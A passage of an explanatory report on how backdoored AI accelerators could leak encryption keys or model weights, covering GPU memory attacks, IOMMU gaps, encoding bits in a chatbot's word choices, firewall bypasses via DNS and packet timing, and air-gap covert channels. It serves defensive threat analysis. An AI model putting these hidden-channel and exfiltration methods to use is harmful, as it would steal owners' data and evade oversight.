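Most internet traffic also needs a continuing connection, in which the two ends number the data, acknowledge what arrives and resend what doesn't. The circuit would therefore have to store a record of what had been sent and acknowledged. Many companies only let their servers reach the internet through a proxy, which makes connections on their behalf, and the circuit might need a password to use it. Every extra packet would add to the counters on the card and the switch.

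The backdoor must also do all of this at thousands of sites its designer has never seen, without causing a single crash that an engineer traces back to the GPU. A backdoor that could do so would be closer in complexity to a small operating system than to a few thousand hidden transistors.

This is a convincing argument against a simple, self-contained circuit in a PCIe card, but parts of it are weaker than they look. Sending a key does not require a continuing connection. The key is 32 bytes long, and the simplest kind of internet packet adds 28 bytes of headers, so the sender can transmit the whole message once, in 60 bytes. A circuit able to read main memory could also copy working addresses from a packet that the server had already built.

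The hidden function could also be in firmware rather than fixed logic. Gu and colleagues describe three small processors inside the H100 that handle security and management. One of them, the GPU System Processor, starts the GPU, manages its resources and exchanges messages with the driver. Altered firmware on a processor like this could hold far more complex instructions than a small trojan circuit, and its maker could change them after the sale.

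The argument's main weakness is that it assumes the backdoor must supply its own protocol stack. The server already has one, with addresses, routes and proxy passwords.

### Borrowing the server's connection

A GPU that can write anywhere in main memory can take over the operating system. It could change a running program or give an unprivileged program full control of the machine. That program could then open a network connection in the ordinary way, using the server's own software to run the protocol stack. The argument that a protocol stack is too hard to implement in a circuit would therefore not apply.

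Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the memory access on NVIDIA hardware, using GPU code that read secrets from main memory and corrupted calculations on the CPU. In another attack, they replaced the firmware of a small processor on the GPU card with a version that still did its normal job but could read and write any part of main memory. They needed brief administrator-level access to install the firmware, but a vendor would not need it.

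NVIDIA has since made such tampering harder for outsiders. According to Gu and colleagues, a security processor in the H100 checks NVIDIA's digital signature on the GPU System Processor's software before launching it. The check would not stop NVIDIA itself, or anyone who stole its signing key or compelled the company to use it.

A backdoor could also avoid the operating system by changing data that the server is going to send anyway. An accelerator in a chatbot service helps choose every word of an answer. When two words are almost equally likely, a hidden function could pick one to mean 0 or the other to mean 1. The spy would only have to use the service as a customer and read the reply. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the server encrypts the answer after the accelerator has altered it.

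If one word in ten could carry a bit, sending a 256-bit key would take 2,560 words, about the length of a long magazine article, and sending a terabyte of weights would take 80 trillion words.

This is hard for a circuit fixed in silicon. The chip processes arrays of numbers, and the circuit would have to recognize which of them determine the next word, in software that changes every few months. Firmware or a driver could keep up with such changes more easily. Random choice among likely words would also add noise. The method fails if the answers never reach anyone who works with the spy.

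### What an IOMMU blocks

The standard defense against a device that misuses DMA is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. Without one, a GPU can read and write all of main memory. The IOMMU looks up each device address the GPU uses in a table that the operating system maintains, and blocks the transfer if the table has no entry for that address or does not permit the kind of access requested.

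The protection depends on the settings. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* notes that mainstream computers have had an IOMMU for more than a decade and that NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft recommend it. But a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) says that it is disabled by default in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. Some cluster operators also relax it so that GPUs and network cards can exchange data directly at full speed.

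An IOMMU can have gaps even when it is enabled. It caches recently used table entries, and the operating system has to clear the cached entry when it withdraws a device's permission. Zhu and colleagues exploited this arrangement to reach forbidden memory, even in the mode people had considered most secure.

Data can leave an accelerator by several routes that an IOMMU isn't designed to block. The IOMMU doesn't inspect the answers a GPU legitimately returns, so it can't stop a message hidden in them. On-chip Ethernet bypasses main memory, so it bypasses the IOMMU too. The GPU must also share some memory with its driver, and in 2026 researchers showed how much damage a hostile GPU could do through that shared memory alone.

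### The 2026 attacks on GPU memory

These attacks begin with Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Reading the same rows of memory cells over and over makes charge leak from neighboring rows, until some bits there flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A program can use this to change data it has no permission to change.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 high-end NVIDIA GPUs and found that nearly all the RTX A6000 workstation cards among them were vulnerable to bit flips. They then used flipped bits to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is. This let an ordinary user's program take control of the whole GPU, point some of the GPU's addresses at the server's main memory, and read and write all of that memory.

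According to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), that attack and a similar one called GeForge worked with the IOMMU disabled. GPUBreach later took over the server with the IOMMU enabled, so owners could no longer reasonably assume that switching it on made them safe.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that succeeded even though the IOMMU restricted the captured GPU to the buffers that the driver had set aside for communication. The driver was written to expect messages from the GPU's own management processors in those buffers, and it used the numbers in the messages without checking that they were sensible. By changing one number, the researchers made the driver copy too much data and overwrite part of its own memory. Because the driver runs with the operating system's full privileges, this gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

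Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used unchecked data from the GPU. Their attack on the driver worked across a wide range of driver versions and did not depend on the GPU model. They confirmed this on a laptop GPU and on an L4 server card, where they simulated the bit flips because they had not observed real ones. The attack required some information about the layout of the operating system's memory, which they assumed an attacker could get by other means.

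The original GPUBreach attack assumed that error-correcting memory was off. Such memory stores extra bits so that the chip can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. GPUThor removed that limit by producing 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks. It gained full control of a server with an A6000 card even with error correction on, and it assumed that the IOMMU was on too. NVIDIA updated its security guidance in response in August 2026, according to a notice from OSG (2026), a research computing consortium.

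The bit flips occurred on cards with GDDR6 memory. Large data center accelerators such as the H20 use HBM instead, and Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on it. This difference matters less for hardware backdoors, because Rowhammer was only a way for an outsider to gain control of an uncompromised GPU. A GPU with a suitable backdoor would be under the attacker's control from the start, so the attacker would need only the second half of GPUBreach, the attack on the driver.

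None of these papers found a backdoor. Thomas and Francillon would call the unchecked number in the driver deniable if someone had planted it, but programmers often make this mistake, and nothing suggests that anyone at NVIDIA made it on purpose. The problem also extends beyond GPUs. Lin and colleagues summarize earlier work on Thunderclap, a custom-built malicious device that took over computers through weaknesses in their operating systems while the IOMMU was on.

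Lin and colleagues propose that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. It would copy each message to a place the GPU can't reach, check the copy, and only then use it. This would help against a trojan added by a foundry or supplier, but less against a malicious vendor, because the vendor also writes the driver. Part of NVIDIA's driver is open source, so outsiders can read that part and look for missing checks.

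Confidential computing, which encrypts a program's data while the program is running, offers only partial protection. On the CPU side, it treats devices as untrusted and keeps them out of the program's private memory. But Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's version extends the trusted zone to include the GPU, because the GPU has to work on unencrypted data. This version is meant to protect the GPU's work from a hostile server operator. A compromised GPU would already have access to the weights.

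### Keys and weights

The time to send stolen data is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key takes 256 seconds. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so it needs a much faster connection:

| Speed | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4.3 minutes | 250,000 years |
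| 1,000 bits per second | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 0.26 milliseconds | 93 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 0.26 microseconds | 2.2 hours |

Almost any leak is fast enough to steal a key, but stealing a large model takes something like a real network connection. A spy could steal the weights faster by compressing them or taking only part of the model, but halving a 250-year transfer would still leave 125 years.

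Each H100 in the study by Gu and colleagues had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights would fill at least 13 of them. A backdoor in one chip would, by itself, have access only to the weights stored on that chip. To steal the whole model, a spy would need backdoors in many of the chips, or one backdoor that could collect data from the other chips over NVLink.

A stolen key is useful only in combination with something else. The key to an encrypted model is useless without a copy of the model, and the key to network traffic is useless without a recording of the traffic. A key that lets its holder log in to the server is far more dangerous, because a spy who gets those 32 bytes could download a terabyte of weights over the owner's own connection.

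A spy with a working connection could send out a terabyte over 30 days at about 3 megabits per second, which is 0.03% of a 10-gigabit internet link. An operator who watched only total traffic volume could easily miss that, but a steady stream to an unfamiliar address would be much easier to notice.

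## What does a firewall show about the chips behind it?

Whether a firewall would stop a backdoored chip from sending data out depends on the firewall's rules, its own security and the cabling around it.

### How a firewall checks a packet

The simplest firewall, a packet filter, ignores a packet's content and reads only its headers. Scarfone and Hoffman (2009), in *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, a guide from NIST, list what it can check: the addresses of the sender and the destination, the protocol, the direction of travel and often the ports. A port is a number that identifies a particular service on a machine. A small AI company might use these rules, with the firewall applying the first one that matches:

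| From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any address on the internet | The company's public web server | 443 (encrypted web traffic) | Allow |
| GPU servers | The software supplier's download server | 443 | Allow |
| Anything | Anywhere | Any | Block |

The last row makes this a "deny by default" policy. Without it, the firewall would stop only explicitly forbidden traffic, and a hidden circuit could send the 60-byte packet described earlier, containing an encryption key, to any address not explicitly blocked. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend denying both incoming and outgoing traffic by default. They also note that most organizations set looser rules for outgoing traffic because their users need to reach millions of outside machines.

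The firewall doesn't need a separate rule to admit replies. When a GPU server opens a permitted connection, the firewall records the addresses, ports and stage of the connection in a state table, then lets through packets that match. If an outsider forges a packet to look like part of an existing connection, the firewall finds no matching entry and drops it. Some protocols, including UDP, which carries most DNS lookups, don't formally open or close connections. For these, the firewall stores the addresses and ports for a set time and accepts a reply only if a request went out first.

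More advanced firewalls also inspect content, so they can recognize a suspiciously long username or a chat program using a port meant for web pages. A proxy accepts the inside machine's connection and opens a separate one to the destination, so the two machines never connect directly.

Encryption hides the content from all of these checks, though the firewall can still read the outer addresses and measure packet size and timing. The owner has to decide in advance whether the firewall should let through traffic it can't read. Some proxies can decrypt a message, examine it and encrypt it again, but Scarfone and Hoffman say these proxies pass along whatever they can't decrypt. Even a readable message may reveal little, since a stolen 32-byte key looks like any other random string.

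### The argument and its premises

With strict rules, an owner can make a valid argument from four premises:

1. Every route out of the network passes through the firewall.
2. The firewall allows connections only to listed destinations.
3. Those destinations are trustworthy, so none of them will relay data to a spy.
4. The firewall enforces its rules, and nobody but the owner controls it.

If all four are true, a chip cannot open its own connection to an unlisted server, either directly or through a relay.

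This argument is stronger than the protocol-stack argument because it doesn't depend on what the chip can do. Even if a backdoor could build valid packets, or take over the server's operating system and use its connection, the firewall would still drop anything addressed to an unlisted server. But the firewall has to be a separate device. Scarfone and Hoffman warn that an attacker with administrator rights on a server can disable a firewall running on it. RDMA traffic may also get past such a firewall because it bypasses the operating system's protocol stack.

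In the simplest case, a circuit in the chip tries to contact its maker's server. The firewall in a network like this blocks the packet and, if the owner has turned on logging, records the attempt. It also blocks remote commands sent straight to the chip, and pings from landmark servers the owner hasn't approved, because they arrive from outside without matching a rule or an entry in the state table.

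The argument covers only connections the chip opens itself. It does not cover a shutdown on a preset date, information the chip adds to permitted traffic, or a command that arrives inside a customer's question.

### Routes around the firewall

A firewall can't filter packets that never reach it. Scarfone and Hoffman observe that many organizations are supposed to have a single entry point to their network but acquire others informally, often against their own policy. Traffic that the main firewall would have blocked can then enter through an unguarded entry point, and data can leave the same way.

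In an AI cluster, the out-of-band management network is a second route out for data, because it reaches every server's management controller and often has its own uplink. If a compromised controller passed on data from a GPU, the data would leave through that uplink and the main firewall would have no record of it. An owner can fix this by putting an equally strict firewall on the management uplink.

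Machines inside the network can also relay data to each other. Traffic between two internal servers often doesn't cross a firewall, so a compromised GPU server that is allowed to contact only one outside address could pass its data to the company's mail server, which is allowed to contact almost anyone. The list of permitted destinations protects the GPU servers only if it also applies to every machine they can reach.

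Owners can check this premise more easily than the others, by tracing cables, reading switch settings and testing which machines can reach each other. But they have to repeat the check, because one new cable or changed setting can open another route.

### SolarWinds

The 2020 SolarWinds intrusion tested these defenses against a real backdoor. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) describes how Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network monitoring software. Customers could download those updates from late March to early June 2020. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code and that the intruders broke into fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

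This backdoor was in software, but a hardware backdoor that had taken over a server would face the same firewalls. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first public analysis, describes how it behaved:

1. It waited 12 to 14 days before doing anything.
2. It looked up an internet name that contained an encoded form of the victim's own network name. The attackers ran the server that answered, so the lookup told them whom they had reached.
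3. Their answer either shut the backdoor down for good or directed it to another server for orders.
4. It exchanged web messages with that server, in a format copied from Orion's usage-reporting program. It scattered stolen data among meaningless entries, and the attackers hid their commands in strings of digits that looked like ordinary program data.

The attackers also mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country. A firewall that allowed outgoing web traffic was unlikely to block any of this. Inspecting the content would have shown messages that resembled Orion's, coming from a server that ran Orion.

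Senator Ron Wyden asked the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) whether a firewall that blocked the Orion servers' outgoing connections would have neutralized the malware. CISA (2021) agreed, and reported that some networks with this configuration had blocked the malware's connection attempts and suffered no further intrusion. This is the best practical evidence for the firewall argument, since a simple rule defeated a real backdoor built by skilled attackers. CISA added that the measure doesn't work against every kind of intrusion and that some agencies may be unable to adopt it.

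Inspecting traffic for suspicious behavior was much less effective. CISA's monitoring system, EINSTEIN, did not detect the backdoor, because nobody yet knew which addresses or patterns to look for. According to CISA, commercial tools that look for unusual behavior without relying on known addresses or patterns also failed in both government and private companies.

### Name lookups

Blocking connections does not necessarily block name lookups. To translate a name into an address, most servers query a resolver inside the network, which queries outside servers on their behalf. A query for a name in a spy's domain will eventually reach the spy's server, even though the machine that made it never connected to anything outside.

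Sandin and Ware, writing for the network company Infoblox, describe a passive mode in which the SolarWinds backdoor sent only these lookups, each carrying the victim's network name. A single name can be up to 253 characters long, enough to hold a 256-bit key. An owner can close this route by limiting the resolver to approved names, but a firewall rule that only permits the resolver's traffic leaves it open.

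### Trusted suppliers and unknown customers

An owner's list of approved destinations usually includes suppliers, because servers need drivers, security fixes and licenses. If the chip's maker may have planted a backdoor, allowing connections to the maker's servers undermines the third premise. For example, an operator that uses Fleet Intelligence must allow an encrypted connection to NVIDIA. The firewall can show where the connection goes and how much data it carries, but not whether the data is limited to temperatures and error counts.

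The malicious SolarWinds updates carried the company's valid digital signature and came from its official website, so allowing updates only from the official source would not have kept them out. An owner can instead download updates on a separate machine, check them there and carry them to the accelerators, which then have no connection to the supplier. This blocks a return path for stolen data, but a malicious update could still get in.

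The owner of a public AI service can't list its customers in advance. Anyone may open a connection to the web server, and the firewall's state table lets the reply out. A spy who signs up as a customer therefore becomes a permitted destination, and a backdoor that alters the choice of words in an answer would produce traffic that no firewall rule could distinguish from normal use. This makes the firewall argument much stronger for a closed training cluster than for a public chatbot.

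### Leaks through packet timing

Data can also leak when every premise is true. In *Keyboards and Covert Channels* (Shah, Molina and Blaze, 2006), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built a small device called a JitterBug that sits between a keyboard and a computer. It has no network interface and changes no software on the computer. It records a password as the user types it, then leaks the password by slightly delaying later keystrokes.

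This works because programs for controlling a remote computer usually send each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user types it. A delay at the keyboard therefore delays the packet, and an eavesdropper anywhere along the network path can measure that delay. Encryption hides the letter in each packet but not when the packet was sent.

The JitterBug puts one bit into the gap between two keystrokes. In its usual setting it adds less than 20 milliseconds to each keystroke, so that the gap becomes a multiple of 20 milliseconds for a 0, or a multiple of 20 plus 10 for a 1. To send the bits 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it would change the gaps like this:

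| Bit to send | Original gap (ms) | Gap after the delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 140 |
| 1 | 145 | 150 |
| 0 | 333 | 340 |
| 1 | 813 | 830 |
| 1 | 140 | 150 |

Shah and colleagues replayed recorded typing through the device in Philadelphia and measured the packets at six sites between 14 and 23 network hops away. At most 1% of the bits were wrong at the five sites in the United States and Switzerland, and 4.5% were wrong in Singapore. When the researchers grouped the bits into blocks, a more realistic arrangement, they lost roughly 10% to 20% of the data at the nearer sites and almost 40% in Singapore, mostly because the receiver discarded damaged blocks. A spy can tolerate these losses because the device can send the same password repeatedly. An eight-character password takes only 64 bits, which the device can send during a couple of lines of typing.

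The firewall's rules make no difference here, because the user opened the connection, the destination may be trustworthy, and the JitterBug adds no packets. But the spy must be able to observe the traffic, which is realistic for an intelligence agency but not for most criminals.

An accelerator could in principle leak data through timing too, because it determines when each word of a chatbot's answer is ready. If the service sent 20 words a second in separate packets and each gap carried one bit, a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds to send. A terabyte of weights would take more than 12,000 years. These figures are extrapolated from a keyboard experiment. Unlike a keyboard, an AI service handles many customers' requests together and may send several words in one packet, which would blur or erase the signal.

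A defender can sometimes detect a leak hidden in packet timing. When Shah and colleagues plotted the gaps between packets, the JitterBug's traffic formed visible bands at multiples of 10 milliseconds. Varying the pattern with a secret sequence removed the bands, though they did not claim that this made the leak undetectable. A proxy that releases packets on a fixed schedule would remove most of the timing information but would slow replies.

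### When the firewall has the backdoor

The fourth premise was false for some firewalls made by Juniper Networks, an American network equipment company. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. These devices serve as firewalls and also run virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that connect an organization's sites over the internet. The code created two separate backdoors.

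One was a fixed password that somebody had added by April 2013. Anyone who knew it could log in remotely as an administrator, change the firewall's rules to let data out to an unlisted server, and then change them back.

The other backdoor let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic. Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed how it worked from dozens of versions of the firmware. ScreenOS made its encryption keys with Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency had designed. Dual EC uses two public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. From a secret number s, it calculates an output and its next secret state:

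output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

Here x() means the first coordinate of a point. The two results look unrelated, but suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can work back from the output to the point sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. Anyone who knows it can predict everything the generator will produce afterward, including encryption keys. Nobody is known to be able to calculate d from P and Q alone, but whoever chooses Q can choose it so that they know d.

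Juniper had said that it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have prevented the attack. The second generator never ran because of an error in a loop counter. ScreenOS also sent 32 random bytes at the start of each VPN connection, 30 of which came from a single output, so an attacker had to guess only two bytes, or 65,536 possibilities. The previous version had sent 20 bytes, too few for a practical attack. These changes all arrived in one release in 2008 and, as far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made them. Whether anyone knew the d for Juniper's original Q is unknown.

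In 2012, an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another, and that change alone gave the capability to whoever knew the new d. To confirm the attack was practical, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and recorded three VPN connections of different types. They decrypted each one using only the packets from that connection.

The altered Q stayed in official releases for more than three years. The generator's output looked as random as before, so no test of the device's traffic could have exposed the change. CERT/CC, a center that warns the public about security flaws, published Juniper's statement that "there is no way to detect that this vulnerability was exploited". Juniper also said it knew of no malicious use.

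The VPN backdoor would expose an AI chip owner's model weights as they traveled between two data centers, even if both data centers were trustworthy and none of the accelerators had a backdoor. A spy with a backdoored chip would also have to compromise the firewall to get data out through one that blocks it. Compromising both products is harder than compromising one, especially if unrelated companies make them, but the ScreenOS case shows that a capable intruder can compromise a firewall.

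### What clean logs prove

A complete firewall log sets an upper limit on how much data could have left through the routes and during the period it covers. Suppose the log shows that a cluster sent out 2 gigabytes in 30 days. Those packets could have carried at most 0.2% of a terabyte of uncompressed weights, so nobody stole the whole model that way. But 2 gigabytes could hold more than 60 million encryption keys.

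The byte count also leaves out any data encoded in the gaps between packets. If those 2 gigabytes left in 1,000-byte packets, there were 2 million packets, and one bit per gap would add another 250 kilobytes.

An owner needs to know that the firewall's log is accurate and complete. In a statement quoted by The Register (2015), Juniper warned that a skilled attacker who used the ScreenOS password would probably delete the log entries that recorded the login. The security company Rapid7 (2015) pointed out that copies sent to a separate logging server would survive. However, that server can't preserve entries that a compromised firewall never writes.

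Old logs can become more useful as investigators learn what to look for. After investigators identified the SolarWinds attackers' servers, CISA used EINSTEIN's traffic records to find agencies that might be compromised. The same records had triggered no alarm during the intrusion. GAO found that investigators had less evidence to collect because some agencies had preserved less data than others.

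A backdoor that hasn't activated leaves no trace in firewall logs. On a server with the malicious Orion update, the first ten days of logs would have looked clean because the backdoor was still dormant. A backdoor in a chip could stay dormant for years, or indefinitely if it needs a command that is never sent.

A backdoor may also be active at only a few sites. The SolarWinds intruders broke into fewer than one in 180 of the customers who could have received their code. If thousands of operators kept good logs and found no unexplained connections, that would be strong evidence that the chips don't routinely contact their maker, but little evidence against a backdoor reserved for a handful of targets.

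## Can data leave a machine that has no network connection?

An owner who does not trust a firewall can remove the connection it guards. People call at least three arrangements "isolated", and each blocks different things.

In the weakest form of isolation, a machine has no direct route to the internet but is still on a local network, so another machine in the building could relay data out from a chip in the isolated machine.

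An air gap means having no outside network connection. It usually surrounds a whole AI cluster, because the accelerators have to exchange data with each other to train a large model. A compromised chip could pass data to thousands of servers inside the gap, but no packet can leave over the owner's network. Power, heat, radio waves and people still cross the gap.

Governments go further with sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are shielded rooms for secret work. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post about the H20 allegations, explained that SCIFs block radio and sound, and filter whatever has to cross the walls, such as incoming power and waste heat. Guards can also control which people, phones and disks go in and out.

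### What metal racks and walls block

Robinson used shielding to argue that the claims about the H20 made little technical sense. The chips go into metal racks that act as Faraday shields, which block radio waves, and the buildings around them do the same. A satellite positioning receiver in a chip would therefore pick up nothing. A shutdown order would have to arrive by radio or by wire, and a military operator can block both fairly easily. Another commenter, Matthias Urlichs, added that little else would reveal the chip's location, since its driver and operating system are much the same everywhere and many data centers use private network addresses.

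A third commenter objected that nobody needs satellites to find a data center, because its location is usually public and it has to be online to be useful. Robinson replied that he meant military sites, which would be hidden and disconnected. His argument therefore applies to a secret air-gapped cluster but not to an ordinary cloud provider.

The argument is convincing for satellite positioning. A GPS signal reaches the ground at about a ten-quadrillionth of a watt, so a roof can block it, and a receiver inside a steel server would almost certainly not detect it.

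It is weaker for commands sent by radio, because a nearby transmitter can be far more powerful than a satellite signal. Ordinary racks also let some radio waves through. Their doors have holes for cooling air, long gaps between panels leak, and a cable can pick up a signal outside the rack and carry it in. Many buildings let in enough radio for a mobile phone to work.

A device can receive data by radio even if it has no radio hardware. In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) sent data to a small circuit board whose wiring acted as an antenna. The board recorded the tiny voltage changes that the signal caused, and a separate computer decoded the message, though the researchers think a compromised device could do the decoding itself. At 1,000 bits per second, the decoded message had no errors from 3 meters away, and about 6% of its bits were wrong from 20 meters. The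 method also worked from 5 meters away through a concrete wall. All 14 devices the researchers tested, including eight cryptocurrency wallets and a drone, were sensitive to radio in this way.

A shutdown command could fit into 64 bits, which would take less than a tenth of a second to send at that speed. But the attacker needs code already on the device and a transmitter nearby. The researchers tested bare boards, not servers, and a metal enclosure blocked the signal. The weakest signal they used was more than a trillion times stronger than a GPS signal, so the method would not let a chip determine its location from satellites.

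Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through Faraday cages, and *BeatCoin* (2018) notes that they could carry a cryptocurrency key out of one within minutes. Robinson limited his claim to radiated energy, so it does not cover vibrations, which can travel through a building's structure, or heat, which cooling air or water carries out of the building.

### Radio, power, sound and heat

A covert channel is a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it. Researchers have built many for air-gapped computers. In most of them, a program makes part of the machine alternate between busy and idle, which changes its radio noise, temperature or power draw, and a nearby sensor turns the changes back into bits.

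In *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024), malware on three desktop PCs sent data to a nearby radio receiver using radio noise from the connections between each computer's processor and its memory. At 100 bits per second, the receiver made no errors from up to 7 meters away. At 1,000 bits per second, it worked from up to 3 meters away, with 2% to 4% of bits wrong. Speeds of 5,000 bits per second and above mostly produced error rates over 5%.

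In *PowerHammer* (2018), Guri, Zadov and colleagues sent data out of a computer through its power lines. Their malware varied the processor's workload, which changed the current, and a probe clamped around a power cable measured the changes. With the probe on a desktop PC's own cable, they received 1,000 bits per second without errors. From a server, they received 100 bits per second without errors, but at 500 about a quarter of the bits were wrong. When they moved the probe to the electrical panel that supplied the whole floor, they received only 10 bits per second from the PC, with 4% errors. The probe also needs a way to transmit its measurements, such as Wi-Fi.

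A newer, much slower channel, described in *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), sends data by switching a computer's USB devices on and off. A charging phone or someone watching a mouse's light could read the bits. The speeds given below for sound, magnetism and heat come from the same paper's comparison of earlier channels.

| Signal | Receiver | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Radio noise from memory | Radio receiver 3 to 7 meters away | 100 to 1,000 bits per second |
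| Power draw | Probe on the computer's own cable | Up to 1,000 bits per second |
| Power draw | Probe in the floor's electrical panel | 10 bits per second |
| Sound from speakers | Another computer's speakers or headphones | 10 to 166 bits per second |
| Magnetic field from the processor | Nearby smartphone | Up to 5 bits per second |
| USB power | Phone, or a view of the device | 0.2 to 1 bit per second |
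| Heat | Temperature sensor in the next computer | 1 to 8 bits per hour |

Even the fastest of these channels would take centuries to send a terabyte of weights. The heat channel would take between 32 hours and 11 days to send a single 256-bit key.

### Leaks among thousands of servers

The experiments assume that malware is already on the machine, which is a large assumption for an air-gapped computer. A hardware backdoor would satisfy that assumption from the day of delivery. An accelerator also draws hundreds of watts, so it could vary its power draw by much more than the processors in these tests could.

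Conditions in an AI cluster would be much worse for sending data this way, however. Guri warns that heavy workloads on the same machine can interrupt the radio signal, and Guri and colleagues found that intensive calculation, which AI clusters do all day, sharply increased errors in the power channel. Servers seldom have speakers. Researchers have sent data through the noise of computer fans, but a server hall contains thousands of fans, which could mask the signal.

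A rough calculation shows how much the noise matters. Suppose a backdoor makes one accelerator's power draw jump by 400 watts. A spy measures the supply to a hall of 10,000 accelerators, each of which varies at random by about 100 watts. Independent variations partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of chips:

background variation = 100 W × √10,000 = 10,000 W

The signal is 25 times smaller than the noise. Averaging reduces the noise by the square root of the number of measurements, so the spy would need 25² = 625 measurements just to bring the noise down to the level of the signal. That would slow a channel that could otherwise carry 10 bits per second to about one bit per minute, and a 256-bit key would take more than four hours to send.

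In practice the background noise could be larger, because accelerators in a training run speed up and slow down together. A maker that had put the same backdoor in every chip could overcome the noise by having all 10,000 send the same bit at once. But the chips would need to share the secret and stay synchronized, and the operator would see unexplained jumps of 4 megawatts on the power meters.

A receiver placed close to one rack avoids much of this noise, but somebody has to put it there. A technician who can leave a radio receiver within 7 meters of a server, or clamp a probe to its cable, may find it easier to steal a disk.

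Even so, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes ways to monitor AI clusters, argues that trying to prevent even a single bit from leaking is likely futile. The main risk it describes is a system that does hidden work internally and sends out only the result. For example, a backdoor might search a military site's documents for one project name and send one bit to signal whether the name appears.

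### Hidden radios

A hidden cellular modem is a much more capable way to get data out, because it is built for communication. It has its own protocol stack and connects to a phone company's mast, so it doesn't need to use the server's network card or pass through the owner's firewall. A server with such a modem is not really air-gapped, although its owner may believe it is. At 10 megabits per second, the modem could send a terabyte in about nine days.

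A hidden cellular modem would need power, an antenna, an account that a local phone network will accept, and a signal inside the rack. An efficient antenna for mobile frequencies is usually centimeters long, which makes it easier to hide on a circuit board than inside a chip. Shielding would block the modem's signal, and a radio scan could detect the modem only while it was transmitting. An accelerator has no ordinary use for a mobile connection, so its maker would struggle to explain a modem found on the board.

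### Solar inverters

Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that power grids use. In May 2025, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral said that US experts who take apart grid equipment had found communication devices not listed in the product documents in some Chinese inverters. One source said that experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities normally use firewalls to stop inverters from contacting China directly, but the sources warned that the extra devices could bypass those firewalls.

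The two sources were anonymous and would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo".

The US Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. In a report of January 20, 2026, the department said it had found "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions (Groom, Reuters). Two inverters differed from their documentation, but the department judged the differences unintentional and harmless. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), the department noted that documents often list only the communication features the maker has activated. An inverter can therefore contain an unlisted radio for innocent reasons.

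This finding weakens the original story but doesn't disprove it. A random sample of 30 inverters would miss the malicious radios about 4% of the time if one inverter in ten had one, and about 74% of the time if one in a hundred did. The finding was also about inverters, while the source who mentioned cellular radios was describing batteries.

In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), restricted foreign-made inverters by adding them to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. In August it limited the entry to grid-connected models that have, or can accept, wired or wireless components for remote communication. The rule depends on where an inverter is made and what it can do, so it isn't evidence that anyone found a backdoor.

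### Buses in a mine

Ruter, a Norwegian public transport operator, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. It ran the tests in a disused mine to prevent mobile connections and outside interference, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025).

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus through a Romanian SIM card to update the software and diagnose faults. The connection also reached the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. The tests found no way to watch passengers on either bus, because the cameras were not online.

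The headline of the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) presents a theoretical possibility as a demonstrated one. The text is more careful and includes Ruter's statement that nobody can drive the buses remotely. It also quotes the Danish operator Movia, which said the Norwegian advisers saw the problem in all vehicles with such electronics, not just Chinese ones.

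Ruter found a maintenance connection with a worrying amount of access, not a secret transmitter. The connection was the bus's only link to the outside, and Bus-News reports that removing the SIM card cuts it immediately. Ruter kept the connection but chose to delay incoming updates so that it could inspect them first.

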